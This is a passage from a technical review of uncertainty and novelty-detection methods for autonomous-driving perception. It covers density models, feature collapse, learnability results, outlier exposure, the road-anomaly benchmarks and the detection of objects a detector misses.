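But the theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit, and pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues tested how much this matters by multiplying the pixel values of random noise images until a network reached 99.9% confidence. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, the median factor was 8.1. When they forced the pixel values back into the valid range, confidence still exceeded 95% for 99.9% of the images. At a factor of 8.1, however, nearly nine-tenths of the values reach the maximum, so the image is mostly white with coloured specks. A camera facing a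 low sun might produce something slightly similar. A fallen tree on an otherwise normal road is not far from the training data in this sense, and we can conclude little about it from the theorem.

The same network was also too confident about ordinary photographs. Its average confidence was 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.80 on pictures of house numbers, even though it could not label any of the house numbers correctly. This overconfidence needs a different explanation.

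### Foreign images that look more likely

Density models, which estimate how common an input is instead of choosing a class for it, can also rate unfamiliar images as more likely than familiar ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a normalising flow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on the house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits and house numbers 2.39. Each image has 3,072 values, so the flow rated a typical house number as more likely than a typical CIFAR-10 image by a factor of about 2 to the power of 3,300. Two other types of density model also rated house numbers as more likely. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 images as more likely than house numbers.

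The explanation lies partly in the variance of the images. Consider a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, fitted perfectly to its training data. The average log density of data with mean 0 and variance s² is

−½ ln(2π) − s²/2

This is −1.42 for the training data themselves and −1.04 for foreign data with a variance of 0.25. The foreign data score higher because they lie closer to the centre. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less. Nalisnick and colleagues showed that, for a simplified flow, this difference predicts the higher likelihood of house numbers, whatever the flow's weights. Their derivation is an approximation that assumes equal means, but they also confirmed its main implication directly by showing that making images greyer, which reduces their variance, raised their likelihood. On the road, fog and dusk also reduce contrast, so a density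 model on raw pixels could assign a foggy street a higher likelihood than a clear one.

*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) traces the problem to how flows process images. Each layer of a typical flow predicts some pixels from others, and the likelihood is high when these predictions are accurate. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in any photograph, so a flow trained on images of clothing can also predict the pixels of handwritten digits. The training objective does not rule this out, because, as the paper proves, for any density there is another with the same values at every training image and arbitrarily high values at any finite list of out-of-distribution images. The network's architecture determines which of these solutions training finds. Flows have the capacity to separate two datasets, since they did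 so when the researchers explicitly trained them to give one a low likelihood.

Learned features remove much of the information about neighbouring pixels and keep more about content. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained flows on 1,792 features from a network trained to classify ImageNet. Flows trained on the features of face photographs or house numbers detected the other datasets almost perfectly. Flows trained on the features of CIFAR-10 detected house numbers with an AUROC of only 0.73. This supports Waymo's choice to run its flow on detector features, but the improvement depends on what those features contain.

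Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that even a perfect density model can misjudge novelty. Deciding whether x is novel requires the ratio p(x | novel) / p(x | familiar), and a density model provides only the denominator. In their example, familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and novel values an equally wide one around 2. The familiar density is the same at −2 and 2, yet the ratio is about 0.002 at −2 and 7.4 at 2. A density score ranks inputs correctly only if novel inputs are spread evenly over the space in which it measures density, which nobody can check for scenes that have not yet occurred.

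### A novel object with familiar features

A classifier needs only the features that separate its classes, so it can discard other differences and map a novel object onto the features of a familiar class. This is called feature collapse. If an unknown object and a familiar one have the same features h(x), every score computed from those features is also the same, including softmax confidence, energy, Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbour distance and density under a normalizing flow.

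Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks until it was 95% accurate, then gave it pictures of dogs. Telling cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require the details that distinguish a cat from a dog, and the network's features for the two animals overlapped almost entirely. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Similarly, a segmentation network might recognise road mainly by its smooth grey texture. A grey mattress lying in the lane could then have the same features as road, and the network would confidently label it as drivable.

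To estimate how much information the features had lost, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images, so it had information that no real detector has. It still could not fully separate ImageNet from a set of similar images of other classes. Even with a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was below 0.95. The researchers call the gap to a perfect score irreducible, which is a little too strong. A nonlinear score might do better, and earlier layers of the network may still contain information that the last layer has dropped.

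The distance calculation can also lose useful differences that are still present in the features. In networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues improved Mahalanobis detection by more than 10 percentage points of AUROC on average by keeping only the feature directions that best suited a given novel dataset. But the directions that helped with one dataset hurt detection on others, so developers can't choose them in advance without knowing what the next novel object will be.

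A separate problem is that uncertainty scores measure doubt about which known label to assign. An ImageNet photograph that shows both a desk and a keyboard is familiar but has two plausible labels, so its uncertainty score is high. The scores separated such photographs from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, they could not distinguish striped textures, a class the networks had never seen, from familiar images.

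They conclude that classifiers trained only on familiar data are fundamentally unsuited to detecting novelty. This matters less for a fleet because it is mainly looking for errors, and doubt about the right label is reasonable evidence of an error even if it is poor evidence of novelty. Feature collapse is more serious because it produces both a wrong label and a low score.

### Errors that ensemble members share

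Ensembles can expose errors that depend on a network's random starting weights, because the other members probably won't repeat them, but they cannot expose errors that come from what the members have in common. If the labellers never marked pedestrians behind glass in the training data, every member learns to ignore them. If texture is the easiest way to recognise road, every member may rely on it and mistake a grey mattress for road.

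Suppose each of five detectors misses 5% of pedestrians. If their misses were independent, all five would miss the same pedestrian about three times in ten million. But if a shared cause makes all five miss the same 4% of pedestrians, disagreement among the detectors can reveal at most a fifth of each one's misses, however many detectors are added.

Nalisnick and colleagues found such a shared error in density models. They trained five flows from different starting weights and averaged their likelihoods, hoping to correct the preference for house numbers. The result was nearly identical to a single flow's. Their variance argument predicts this because it does not depend on the weights. The experiment shows that different starting weights are not enough to make errors independent, although it did not test classifiers or detectors.

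More data can make the problem worse, because with unlimited familiar data, epistemic uncertainty would vanish even though novel objects would still exist. Li and colleagues illustrated this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks that represented uncertainty about the weights of its last layer. As they added training data, it got worse at detecting novel images, and its performance approached that of an ordinary single network. The possible versions of the last layer all used the same fixed features, so they had less room to disagree than separately trained networks would. Still, a fleet operator who keeps collecting common scenes should not expect disagreement to become a better novelty signal.

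A related objection to ensembles is that one larger network might do as well with the same amount of computing. The arguments above support this objection for errors that all members share, because a larger network may learn a feature that distinguishes the mattress from the road, while five copies of a small one may all lack it. Where errors vary between members, however, an ensemble can show disagreement about a particular object, which a single prediction cannot. Higher accuracy alone would not show that the ensemble's score is better at flagging errors, so a fair test would compare an ensemble with a single network of equal accuracy and count the errors that each one's score flags.

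### When novelty detection cannot be learned

The failures described so far are specific to certain methods. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask whether any algorithm could avoid them. In their setting, an algorithm trains only on familiar examples and must then sort a mixture of familiar and novel inputs. Novelty detection is learnable if a single algorithm's error approaches the lowest achievable error as the training set grows, for every pair of familiar and novel distributions in a specified collection.

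If the collection includes all possible pairs of familiar and novel distributions, no algorithm succeeds. Familiar and novel inputs may then overlap, and two pairs can share a familiar distribution but require opposite decisions about the same input. The training data are identical in both cases, so an algorithm cannot learn from them which decision is right.

Fang and colleagues proved that even without overlap, learning can fail for families of decision rules whose limited complexity would guarantee success in ordinary classification. Any finite training set leaves gaps, and an input in a gap could be an ordinary scene that nobody has recorded yet or a truly novel one. For standard fully connected networks, when there is no overlap, learning is possible only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are about 10 to the power of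 7,400 possible colour images of just 32 by 32 pixels.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that the problem remains even if the algorithm may use any decision rule and as many examples as each case requires. They also showed that learning is possible if every novel input lies more than a fixed distance τ from every familiar one. The algorithm can then accept everything within τ of a training example and reject the rest, much like a nearest-neighbour score. This rule never accepts a novel input, and its false alarms decline as training examples fill the gaps. Learning is also possible if the familiar and novel distributions do not overlap and one of them has a smooth density.

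Road scenes are unlikely to satisfy the distance condition in the cases that matter most. A small animal changes only a few pixels of a street image, so the image with the animal can be closer to a training image than two ordinary street images are to each other. Distances between features may reflect content better, but feature collapse removes the distance between novel objects and the familiar ones that the network confuses them with. However, the impossibility theorems describe worst cases. They rule out a guarantee that a score will detect every kind of novelty, but a score may still work well for some kinds, such as carnival floats or snow.

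### What the proposed remedies remove

Outlier training adds images that belong to no class and teaches the network to be uncertain about them. Hein and colleagues used images of artificial noise. In a stricter version, they first altered each noise image slightly to make the network as confident as possible, then trained the network to be uncertain about the altered image. The table gives average confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so complete uncertainty corresponds to a confidence of 0.10.

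| Test images | Normal training | With noise | With altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Altered noise | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Other everyday objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Classrooms | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The stricter training removed overconfidence on noise and much of it on house numbers, with no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. It did not reduce overconfidence on everyday objects and classrooms, which resemble the training photographs more closely. The theorem still held, because scaling the inputs far enough produced high confidence even after this training.

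Real photographs make more realistic outliers. In tests by Li and colleagues, training on them improved the detection of most unknown classes but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects with an altered appearance. A driving network trained this way might detect more strange objects but recognise fewer ordinary cars in the rain. The researchers also trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an explicit "other" class. It correctly put bottles and cans in that class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Outlier training thus removes failures on objects that resemble the chosen outliers, but developers cannot choose examples of hazards they don't know about.

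Distance-aware networks build the uncertainty into the architecture. The simplest type, a radial basis function network, computes each logit from the input's distances to the training examples x_l:

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl exp(−γ ‖x − x_l‖²)

Far from all the examples, every term approaches zero, the logits become equal and softmax gives each class the same probability. Hein and colleagues proved this property, which removes the failure in their ReLU theorem completely. In a deep network, however, the distance is usually between features, so the network must also keep different inputs apart. One way to require this is

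‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≥ c ‖x − x′‖

for some constant c above zero. This rules out exact collapse. But if the right-hand side is a distance between pixels, a change of lighting may count for more than a dog in the road. The remedy works to the extent that the distance reflects differences that matter for driving, and it cannot help with an ordinary pedestrian who is close to the training data and still missed.

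Calibration adjusts confidence values to match observed accuracy, so that about 98% of predictions with a confidence of 0.98 are correct. It can remove systematic overconfidence on data like those used for the adjustment. If a calibrated detector reports 1,000 cars at 0.98, a developer can expect about 20 of them to be something else, but can't tell which ones from the score because all 1,000 have the same one. The estimate of 20 errors may also be wrong in new conditions, and it doesn't include objects the detector missed.

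## Tests on labelled images: detecting novelty versus detecting errors

Most published tests on labelled images measure how well a score detects novel inputs, not errors. Novelty detection is easy to test because it only requires two image datasets with different contents. It would be a fair substitute for error detection if networks failed mainly on unfamiliar inputs, so its suitability depends on how many errors they make on familiar ones.

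### What a perfect novelty detector misses

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, compared the two targets directly. An input is in distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data. It is in the model's scope if the network labels it correctly:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here f(x) is the network's label for the input x, and Ω(x) is the true label. So an ordinary pedestrian whom the network misses is in distribution but outside the scope, while a foggy street on which every label is right may be out of distribution but inside the scope. Objects of unknown classes are out of distribution, and they are also outside the scope because any label the network gives them is wrong.

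The scope also has a sharper boundary than the training distribution. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 photographs, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. It is unclear at which factor a photograph leaves the training distribution, but anyone with the labels can check whether the network classified it correctly.

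The main experiment used three sets of small pictures as familiar data: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house numbers, none of which shows driving scenes. It paired each set with nine unfamiliar ones. Three of these contained new classes, three the familiar pictures made brighter, blurred or coarser, and three adversarial attacks, which are small changes calculated to make the network fail. Testing the 27 pairings on two types of network gave 54 test cases.

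The researchers knew where every picture came from, so they could simulate a perfect novelty detector that flags all the unfamiliar pictures and no others. On the new classes, its median recall for errors was below 0.93, so in at least half of those cases it missed more than 7% of the network's errors. On the altered and attacked pictures, its recall was even lower, and the network had labelled many of the flagged pictures correctly.

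Even the figure of 0.93 overstates how well novelty detection finds errors, because these test sets contain so many novel pictures. Suppose a test has 10,000 familiar pictures and 10,000 novel ones, and the network labels 93.7% of the familiar ones correctly. It makes 630 errors on familiar pictures and 10,000 on novel ones, so a perfect novelty detector catches 94% of all errors. With only 100 novel pictures, it would catch 100 of 730 errors, or 14%. Fleet recordings are much closer to the second mixture.

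The choice of target also changed which score looked best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors on all 54 cases: softmax confidence, energy, a version of each that clips unusually large activations, Mahalanobis distance, and Outside-the-Box, which flags inputs whose features fall outside the smallest box around the training features. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for detecting errors, but not for detecting novelty. The benefit of clipping was also easier to see in the error results. A developer who chose a monitor from its novelty results could therefore choose the wrong one for detecting errors.

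Developers can also build a monitor differently if its purpose is to detect errors. The network in one test mislabelled 127 of its own 50,000 training pictures. A novelty detector should treat these pictures as normal because they are familiar, but an error detector should not. Leaving such pictures out when fitting Outside-the-Box slightly raised its average recall for errors, from 0.75 to 0.77, and left precision at about 0.68.

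Tests of novelty are still common. In May 2026, Pasarkar and Dieng judged their diversity score by how well it separated CIFAR and ImageNet images from those in other datasets.

### How the road-scene benchmarks work

Researchers who work on driving usually test novelty detection pixel by pixel. They show a segmentation network trained on the 19 Cityscapes classes images of streets with objects outside those classes, and check whether the score rises on those objects' pixels. This method gives every pixel a score, whereas a box detector gives no score to an object it misses.

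*Fishyscapes* (Blum, 2019) introduced the first public benchmark of this type for urban driving. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) describes its two main parts. Fishyscapes Static consists of Cityscapes images with objects pasted in from a general photo collection, and 30 of these images are available for validation. The other part uses real photographs from Lost and Found, an older dataset of obstacles that researchers placed on German roads, and has 100 images for validation.

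Pasted objects can look wrong in ways that real ones don't, and Lost and Found has few kinds of obstacle. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, therefore collected real images with more variety and kept the labels private, so that developers must submit their predictions to a server. The benchmark has two tracks:

| | Anomaly Track | Obstacle Track |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 100, from the web | 327, mostly new photographs |
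| Target | Any object outside the Cityscapes classes | Any object on the road ahead |
| Kinds of target object | 26 | 31 |
| Area that counts | Nearly the whole image | The road |
| Target pixels, as a share of the image | 13.8% | 0.12% |

Labellers marked some pixels as void, which excludes them from the results. In the Anomaly Track these include mountains, water and street lights, and in the Obstacle Track they include everything beyond the road.

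The usual summary measure is average precision (AP), the area under the curve of precision against recall. A random score has an AP equal to the share of target pixels among the evaluated pixels, which is about 14% in the Anomaly Track and 0.3% in the Obstacle Track. An AP of 16% is therefore close to random in the Anomaly Track but about fifty times the random level in the Obstacle Track. The second standard measure is FPR95, calculated over pixels instead of frames.

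Large objects dominate both measures. Suppose a test contains a carriage of 95,000 pixels and ten boxes of 500 pixels each. A score that finds the whole carriage and none of the boxes has found 95% of the pixels but only one object in eleven. Chan and colleagues therefore also group neighbouring pixels into objects and count an object as found if the prediction overlaps it sufficiently. From the objects found (TP), the false ones (FP) and the missed ones (FN), they compute

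F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

and average it over several overlap requirements. Finding 60 of 100 objects with 20 false ones gives an F1 of 67%.

### From softmax confidence to the methods of 2026

Early results were poor. Blum compared softmax confidence, Bayesian methods and density scores on Fishyscapes and concluded that anomaly detection was "far from solved even for ordinary situations". *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that softmax confidence has an AP of 12.9% on Fishyscapes Static and 1.3% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found. Its FPR95 is 40% and 45% respectively, which is the share of ordinary pixels it wrongly flags when it detects 95% of the anomalous ones.

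*Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025), a survey from the car-parts supplier Continental and the Technical University of Berlin, compares older and newer methods. The table shows some of its results in per cent. "Lost and Found" here is a version of the dataset without the classes that Cityscapes networks are trained to recognise.

| Method | Obstacle Track: AP | FPR95 | Object F1 | Lost and Found: AP | FPR95 | Object F1 |
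|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 15.7 | 16.6 | 6.3 | 30.1 | 33.2 | 10.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 4.9 | 50.3 | 1.1 | 36.8 | 35.6 | 13.0 |
| Ensemble | 1.1 | 77.2 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 82.0 | 2.7 |
| PixOOD | 88.9 | 0.3 | 50.8 | 85.1 | 4.5 | 44.4 |
| RbA | 95.1 | 0.1 | 57.4 | 79.3 | 22.6 | 59.3 |
| Segment-based likelihood ratio | 92.0 | 0.2 | 78.4 | 83.7 | 100 | 72.6 |

The ensemble does very badly, but the entries use different underlying networks, so the results don't fairly compare ensembles with single predictions. Shoeb and colleagues also describe the ensemble score as predictive entropy, and mutual information might have done better.

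RbA owes much of its success to a different kind of output. It uses a network that proposes regions and assigns each a class, and the class values q_k at a pixel do not have to add up to 1. Its score is

−Σ_k tanh(q_k)

A pixel with a high value for one class, such as q = (2, 0, 0), scores −0.96, while a pixel with low values for every class, such as q = (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), scores higher, at −0.30. Softmax would divide a total probability of 1 among the known classes in both cases. PixOOD instead uses DINOv2, a large image network pretrained without labels, to compare the features of each image patch with those of the familiar classes.

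The method in the bottom row has the best object F1 in the table on both datasets, but it also has an FPR95 of 100%. Detecting 95% of the obstacle pixels would therefore require flagging the entire road, so more than 5% of those pixels must score no higher than the lowest-scoring road pixel. The method relies on a network that outlines only the objects it is prompted to outline, and it probably never outlined some of the obstacles. Laskar (2025) likewise attributes high false positive rates on ISSU, a newer road-scene dataset, mainly to undetected anomalies.

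Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, estimate the ratio of novel to familiar density directly, with a small classifier that learns to tell the features of Cityscapes pixels from those of pasted objects. If the training data contain equal numbers of each, then

p(x | novel) / p(x | familiar) = P(novel | x) / P(familiar | x)

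so the classifier's output gives the ratio without a model of either density. The pasted objects are only stand-ins for real hazards, so the researchers made the classifier evidential. Evidence of 7 for "novel" and 1 for "familiar", for example, gives a ratio of (7 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 4.

Across five benchmarks, this method has an average FPR95 of 2.5% and an average AP of 90.91%. An ordinary classifier on the same features reaches 4.4% and 87.4%, so the evidential training helps. The method's FPR95 ranges from 0.19% on the Obstacle Track to 5.8% on the Anomaly Track. Hölle and colleagues describe 2.5% as the lowest average of any current method, but most of the other methods' averages cover fewer datasets. UNO, an extension of the region-based approach that trains on more data, averages 2.4% on the four of these benchmarks for which it has published rates, compared with 2.8% for this method.

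By July 2026 the best results had improved only slightly. In *LARAD*, Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) report an AP of 96.6% in the Anomaly Track, against 96.3% for UNO, and an FPR95 of 0.04% on Fishyscapes Static. On the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes, however, their method has an AP of 77.8% and an FPR95 of 11.6%, against 93.6% and 0.5% for PixOOD. They explain that their method relies on the layout of the scene and is less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles. PixOOD does poorly in the Anomaly Track, with an FPR95 of 54%. A fleet operator therefore can't assume that the best method on one kind of road scene will work on another.

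LARAD still uses softmax confidence as a first stage. The part of the network that searches for strange objects attends only to patches where 1 − max p exceeds 0.1. If the network labels a fallen mattress as road with 95% probability, that part may never process the mattress, so LARAD can still miss confident errors.

### Outlier exposure

Most of the leading methods use outlier exposure. Developers cut objects out of a general photo collection, often COCO, paste them into street images and train the network to respond differently to their pixels. Some methods make the class probabilities for those pixels more equal, and others lower the logits or add a separate class for unknown objects.

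Shoeb and colleagues measured the effect on a single network, which removes the differences between entries in the table above. On Lost and Found, softmax entropy had an AP of 36.9%. Using the largest logit as the score raised AP to 60.2%. Training the network to maximise entropy on pasted COCO objects raised it to 85.4% and lowered FPR95 to 1.2%, but also reduced ordinary segmentation accuracy, measured as the average overlap between predicted and true regions, by about 2 percentage points. Hölle and colleagues avoid this loss by leaving the segmentation network unchanged and training only the added classifier.

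Training with outliers might improve scores on the benchmarks for the wrong reason. The objects in Fishyscapes Static are pasted into the images, so a network that has learned to spot pasting will do well on it. Shoeb and colleagues left it out of their survey for that reason. Results from two methods that train with outliers partly support this suspicion. PEBAL reaches an AP of 83% on Fishyscapes Static but only 5% in the Obstacle Track, and Mask2Anomaly falls from 95% on Static to 46% on the Lost and Found part. Smaller obstacles and a lower share of target pixels would also reduce AP, so pasting cannot explain the whole drop.

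A narrower concern is that the training outliers include the same kinds of object as the test sets. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) tested this with box detectors. A chatbot had suggested 90 kinds of unusual object for training, and 20 of them also occurred in the test sets. Removing those 20 lowered one detector's AP by at most 1.5 points, and removing 20 others lowered it by less than 1 point. A second detector's AP on Lost and Found fell from 29.2% to 25.6% without the overlapping kinds and to 25.1% without the 20 others. The variety of outliers seems to matter more than whether they match the test.

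The general resemblance between the training outliers and the test objects is harder to dismiss. Both are mostly compact things with a foreign texture that stand out from a road. Mu and colleagues argue that networks trained this way learn to detect unusual textures and overlook familiar objects in the wrong place, such as a traffic cone or a rubbish bin in the driving lane. They made over 6,000 training images by moving objects already in Cityscapes onto the road. Adding these to conventional outliers raised AP on RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 web images, from 92.1% to 94.1%. The improvement is modest, but RoadAnomaly mainly contains strange objects such as animals and rocks, so it is a weak test of how well networks detect misplaced familiar ones.

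PixOOD gets good results without outlier exposure. But PixOOD and several of its competitors use DINOv2, whose pretraining images probably included many animals, boxes and tyres. An object outside the Cityscapes labels can therefore still resemble images that DINOv2 was trained on. This is an advantage for a fleet, but it also means the benchmarks may be a poor measure of how well these methods detect objects that are rare everywhere.

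### Why a pixel rate is not a scene rate

The same pixel-level false positive rate can produce very different numbers of falsely flagged scenes. At a rate of 2.5%, a two-megapixel image has on average 50,000 false positive pixels, about as many as a patch of 224 by 224 pixels. If every image contains such a patch, every scene gets a false flag. If the false positives instead fill one image in forty and the other images have none, only 2.5% of scenes do.

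The rates are much lower in the Obstacle Track, where only the road counts. The road covers about 810,000 pixels of each 1920 by 1080 image. Hölle and colleagues' rate of 0.19% therefore amounts to about 1,500 false pixels per image, while an average obstacle in this track covers about 2,100. LARAD's 0.07% still amounts to nearly 600. The rate doesn't show whether these pixels form a harmless fringe around real obstacles or a separate false object in every other image.

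The object-level results are closer to what a reviewer would see, but they also have gaps. Shoeb and colleagues point out that the evaluation deletes predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels. A method can therefore predict ten false fragments of 49 pixels on a road without penalty, and it gets no credit for finding a distant piece of debris of that size. A low F1 can also reflect poor outlines rather than missed objects, and poor outlines would not matter to a reviewer who only needs to know that something is on the road.

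All of these images contain something to find, unlike most frames from a fleet. At LARAD's rates in the Obstacle Track, about 81% of the flagged pixels belong to obstacles. If only one frame in a thousand had an obstacle, that share would fall to about 0.4% with the same network, threshold and false positive rate.

The benchmark is also easier than the road because its thresholds are chosen using the test labels. FPR95 uses the threshold that gives 95% recall on those labels, and the object-level measures use the one with the best pixel F1. A developer has to set a threshold in advance, with few labelled examples of unknown objects. Shoeb and colleagues warn that some methods are so sensitive to this choice that a small change in the threshold affects their performance considerably.

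### Familiar objects, weather and hazard

The problem that Guérin and colleagues identified is worse in the road benchmarks. In the Anomaly Track, every object of a Cityscapes class counts as ordinary. Suppose the network labels a pedestrian as road. A high score on the pedestrian's pixels would give a fleet the flag it needs, but the benchmark counts those pixels as false positives. It counts a low score there as correct, even though the network has made a confident error.

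The Obstacle Track can in principle include objects of known classes, but Chan and colleagues chose stuffed toys, sleighs, tree stumps and other things that networks trained on Cityscapes have no class for. They also removed children and bicycles from Lost and Found because these belong to known classes. This makes the novelty test more consistent, but it means the test doesn't measure how often a score flags a pedestrian or cyclist that the network missed.

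Coverage of weather is limited. The Obstacle Track includes snow and night scenes, but all of Lost and Found comes from clear weather. Chan and colleagues provide another 85 images of night and extreme weather, such as snowstorms, but left them out of their experiments because the images differ so much from the training data. Patches of road that look different from their surroundings count as ordinary, so flagging a wet patch is a false positive even if the network has mistaken it for pavement.

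Some false alarms are not counted in benchmark scores. Mu and colleagues show that LARAD flags distant mountains because its training scenes contained nothing like them. The Anomaly Track treats background mountains as void, so flagging them would not affect LARAD's false positive rate, but a fleet that used such a score to choose what to upload would send many images of mountains.

In 2025, Shoeb and colleagues judged the existing benchmarks saturated. They called for datasets with video, lidar and radar, and with objects that move or are partly hidden. They said scenes in the existing benchmarks are simple mainly for safety reasons, since researchers cannot put a real animal in traffic to photograph it.

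They also object that unknown objects do not all pose the same risk. A roadside billboard is less dangerous than a moving pedestrian in unfamiliar clothing, but a pixel measure gives the billboard more weight if it is larger. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring consequences instead. Safety gain is the hazard that a monitor removes, residual hazard is what remains, and availability cost is the progress that the vehicle loses because of the monitor's alarms. If missing a pedestrian on a crossing has a hazard of 1 and missing one on the pavement 0.05, a monitor that catches only the first has a recall of 50% but removes 95% of the hazard. However, someone has to assign those values, and pixel labels alone do not give enough information to do so.

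## Tests on object detectors: wrong boxes and missed objects

Most uncertainty scores for object detectors apply only to the boxes the detector draws, so a missed object has no score. Finding wrong boxes and finding missed objects are therefore separate problems, and a method that does well on one may be useless for the other.

### How an object ends up without a box

*FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) describes how detectors mislabel or miss unfamiliar objects. Training teaches a detector to find the classes on its list and to ignore everything else in the image. The software then discards all boxes below a confidence threshold. Developers usually pick the threshold that gives the best accuracy on familiar test images, without accounting for how many unfamiliar objects it removes. The detector can label an unfamiliar object as a known class with confidence above the threshold, or the object can be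 missing from the output.

Ilyas and colleagues measured how often a detector misses unfamiliar objects. They trained a detector on ordinary street classes and ran it on RoadObstacle, a set of photographs with 557 labelled obstacles. They counted an obstacle as found if the detector put a box of any class around it, so a tree stump labelled as a pedestrian counted. Even so, the detector found only 142 of the obstacles, or 25.5%. A monitor that scores this detector's boxes could flag at most those 142, even if it never made a mistake.

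### A score for every patch of ground

Some detectors divide the ground around the car into a grid and pass only the cells with a high enough probability of containing an object's centre to the stage that draws boxes. A score computed on the grid also covers the cells that the detector drops, so a missed object can be scored even though it has no box.

Durasov and colleagues tested this with their evidential network, which gives every cell an uncertainty as well as a probability. They used nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 recordings from a car with lidar and six cameras. They tested three detectors, which were FocalFormer3D with lidar alone, FocalFormer3D with lidar and cameras, and DeformFormer3D with lidar. They retrained only the part that produces the grid probabilities. Detection accuracy stayed the same, and the time per frame for the lidar-only FocalFormer3D rose from 109 to 110 milliseconds.

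They compared the method with the entropy of the ordinary output, Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble, and three kinds of ensemble that need less computation because their members share much of it. The table gives averages over the three detectors.

| Source of the uncertainty | Unfamiliar scenes, AUROC | Badly placed boxes, AUROC | Missed objects, recall | Missed objects, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
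| Entropy | 0.44 | 0.55 | 3.8% | 8.0% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.51 | 0.56 | 2.3% | 5.3% |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.52 | 0.58 | 4.8% | 10.0% |
| Masksembles | 0.54 | 0.57 | 5.2% | 10.7% |
| Packed-Ensembles | 0.44 | 0.57 | 3.1% | 6.6% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.57 | 0.57 | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Evidential | 0.66 | 0.62 | 7.4% | 15.2% |

The evidential method has the best average in every column, but all the numbers are low. In the first task, nuScenes was the familiar dataset, Waymo's public dataset was the unfamiliar one, and the score was the mean uncertainty over all cells. The two datasets were recorded in different places with different lidar sensors, so a simple check of the raw data could probably tell them apart. An AUROC of 0.66 is modest for such an easy distinction. The result also depends on the detector. The evidential score's AUROC was 0.77 with cameras and lidar, but only 0.58 on DeformFormer,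 where the deep ensemble reached 0.66.

The comparison is not a strong test of ensembles in general, because all five members of the deep ensemble used the same pretrained network and differed only in the retrained part that produces the grid probabilities. If the output of the shared layers did not distinguish a mattress from the road, no member could distinguish them either.

The second task was to find badly placed boxes, meaning those whose overlap with the true box is less than 30% of the volume the two cover together. This standard is lenient, since a box of the right size around a 4.5-metre-long car has to be about 2.4 metres too far forward or back to count as wrong. The evidential score ranked a badly placed box above an acceptable one 62% of the time, and no other method averaged more than 58%.

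### Looking for missed objects

In principle, the cell of a missed pedestrian should have a low probability and a raised uncertainty, but the method's formulas limit how high that uncertainty can be. The detector drops a cell if its probability, α / (α + β), is below 5%. Because the evidence values α and β are both greater than 1, α + β must be greater than 20 in a dropped cell, so the cell's uncertainty, 1 / (α + β), is below 0.05, a tenth of its maximum. Some dropped cells can still be more uncertain than others, but none can be as uncertain as a cell about which the network has almost no evidence.

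To find missed objects, Durasov and colleagues trained a second output branch on the dropped cells instead of relying on a threshold. The branch used each cell's features, probability and uncertainty to estimate whether the cell contained an object. For every scene, it proposed the 15 most likely locations. A proposal counted as correct if a missed object lay within 2 metres of it, or within 4 metres in a looser version of the test. For the lidar FocalFormer at 2 metres, precision was 15.1% and recall 7.4%, so about 13 of every 15 proposed locations were wrong.

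It is unclear whether the 7.4% recall is a share of the missed objects or of all objects. A precision of 15.1% means about 2.3 correct locations per scene. If these are 7.4% of the missed objects, the detector missed about 31 objects per scene, but the researchers elsewhere count 1,000 scenes as 30,000 boxes, or 30 per scene. (Their "scenes" here must be single frames, since they train on 10,000 or more of them.) So either the test counted nearly every object as missed, or the recall is a share of all objects and the method found more than 7.4% of the missed ones. The ranking of the methods should be the same either way.

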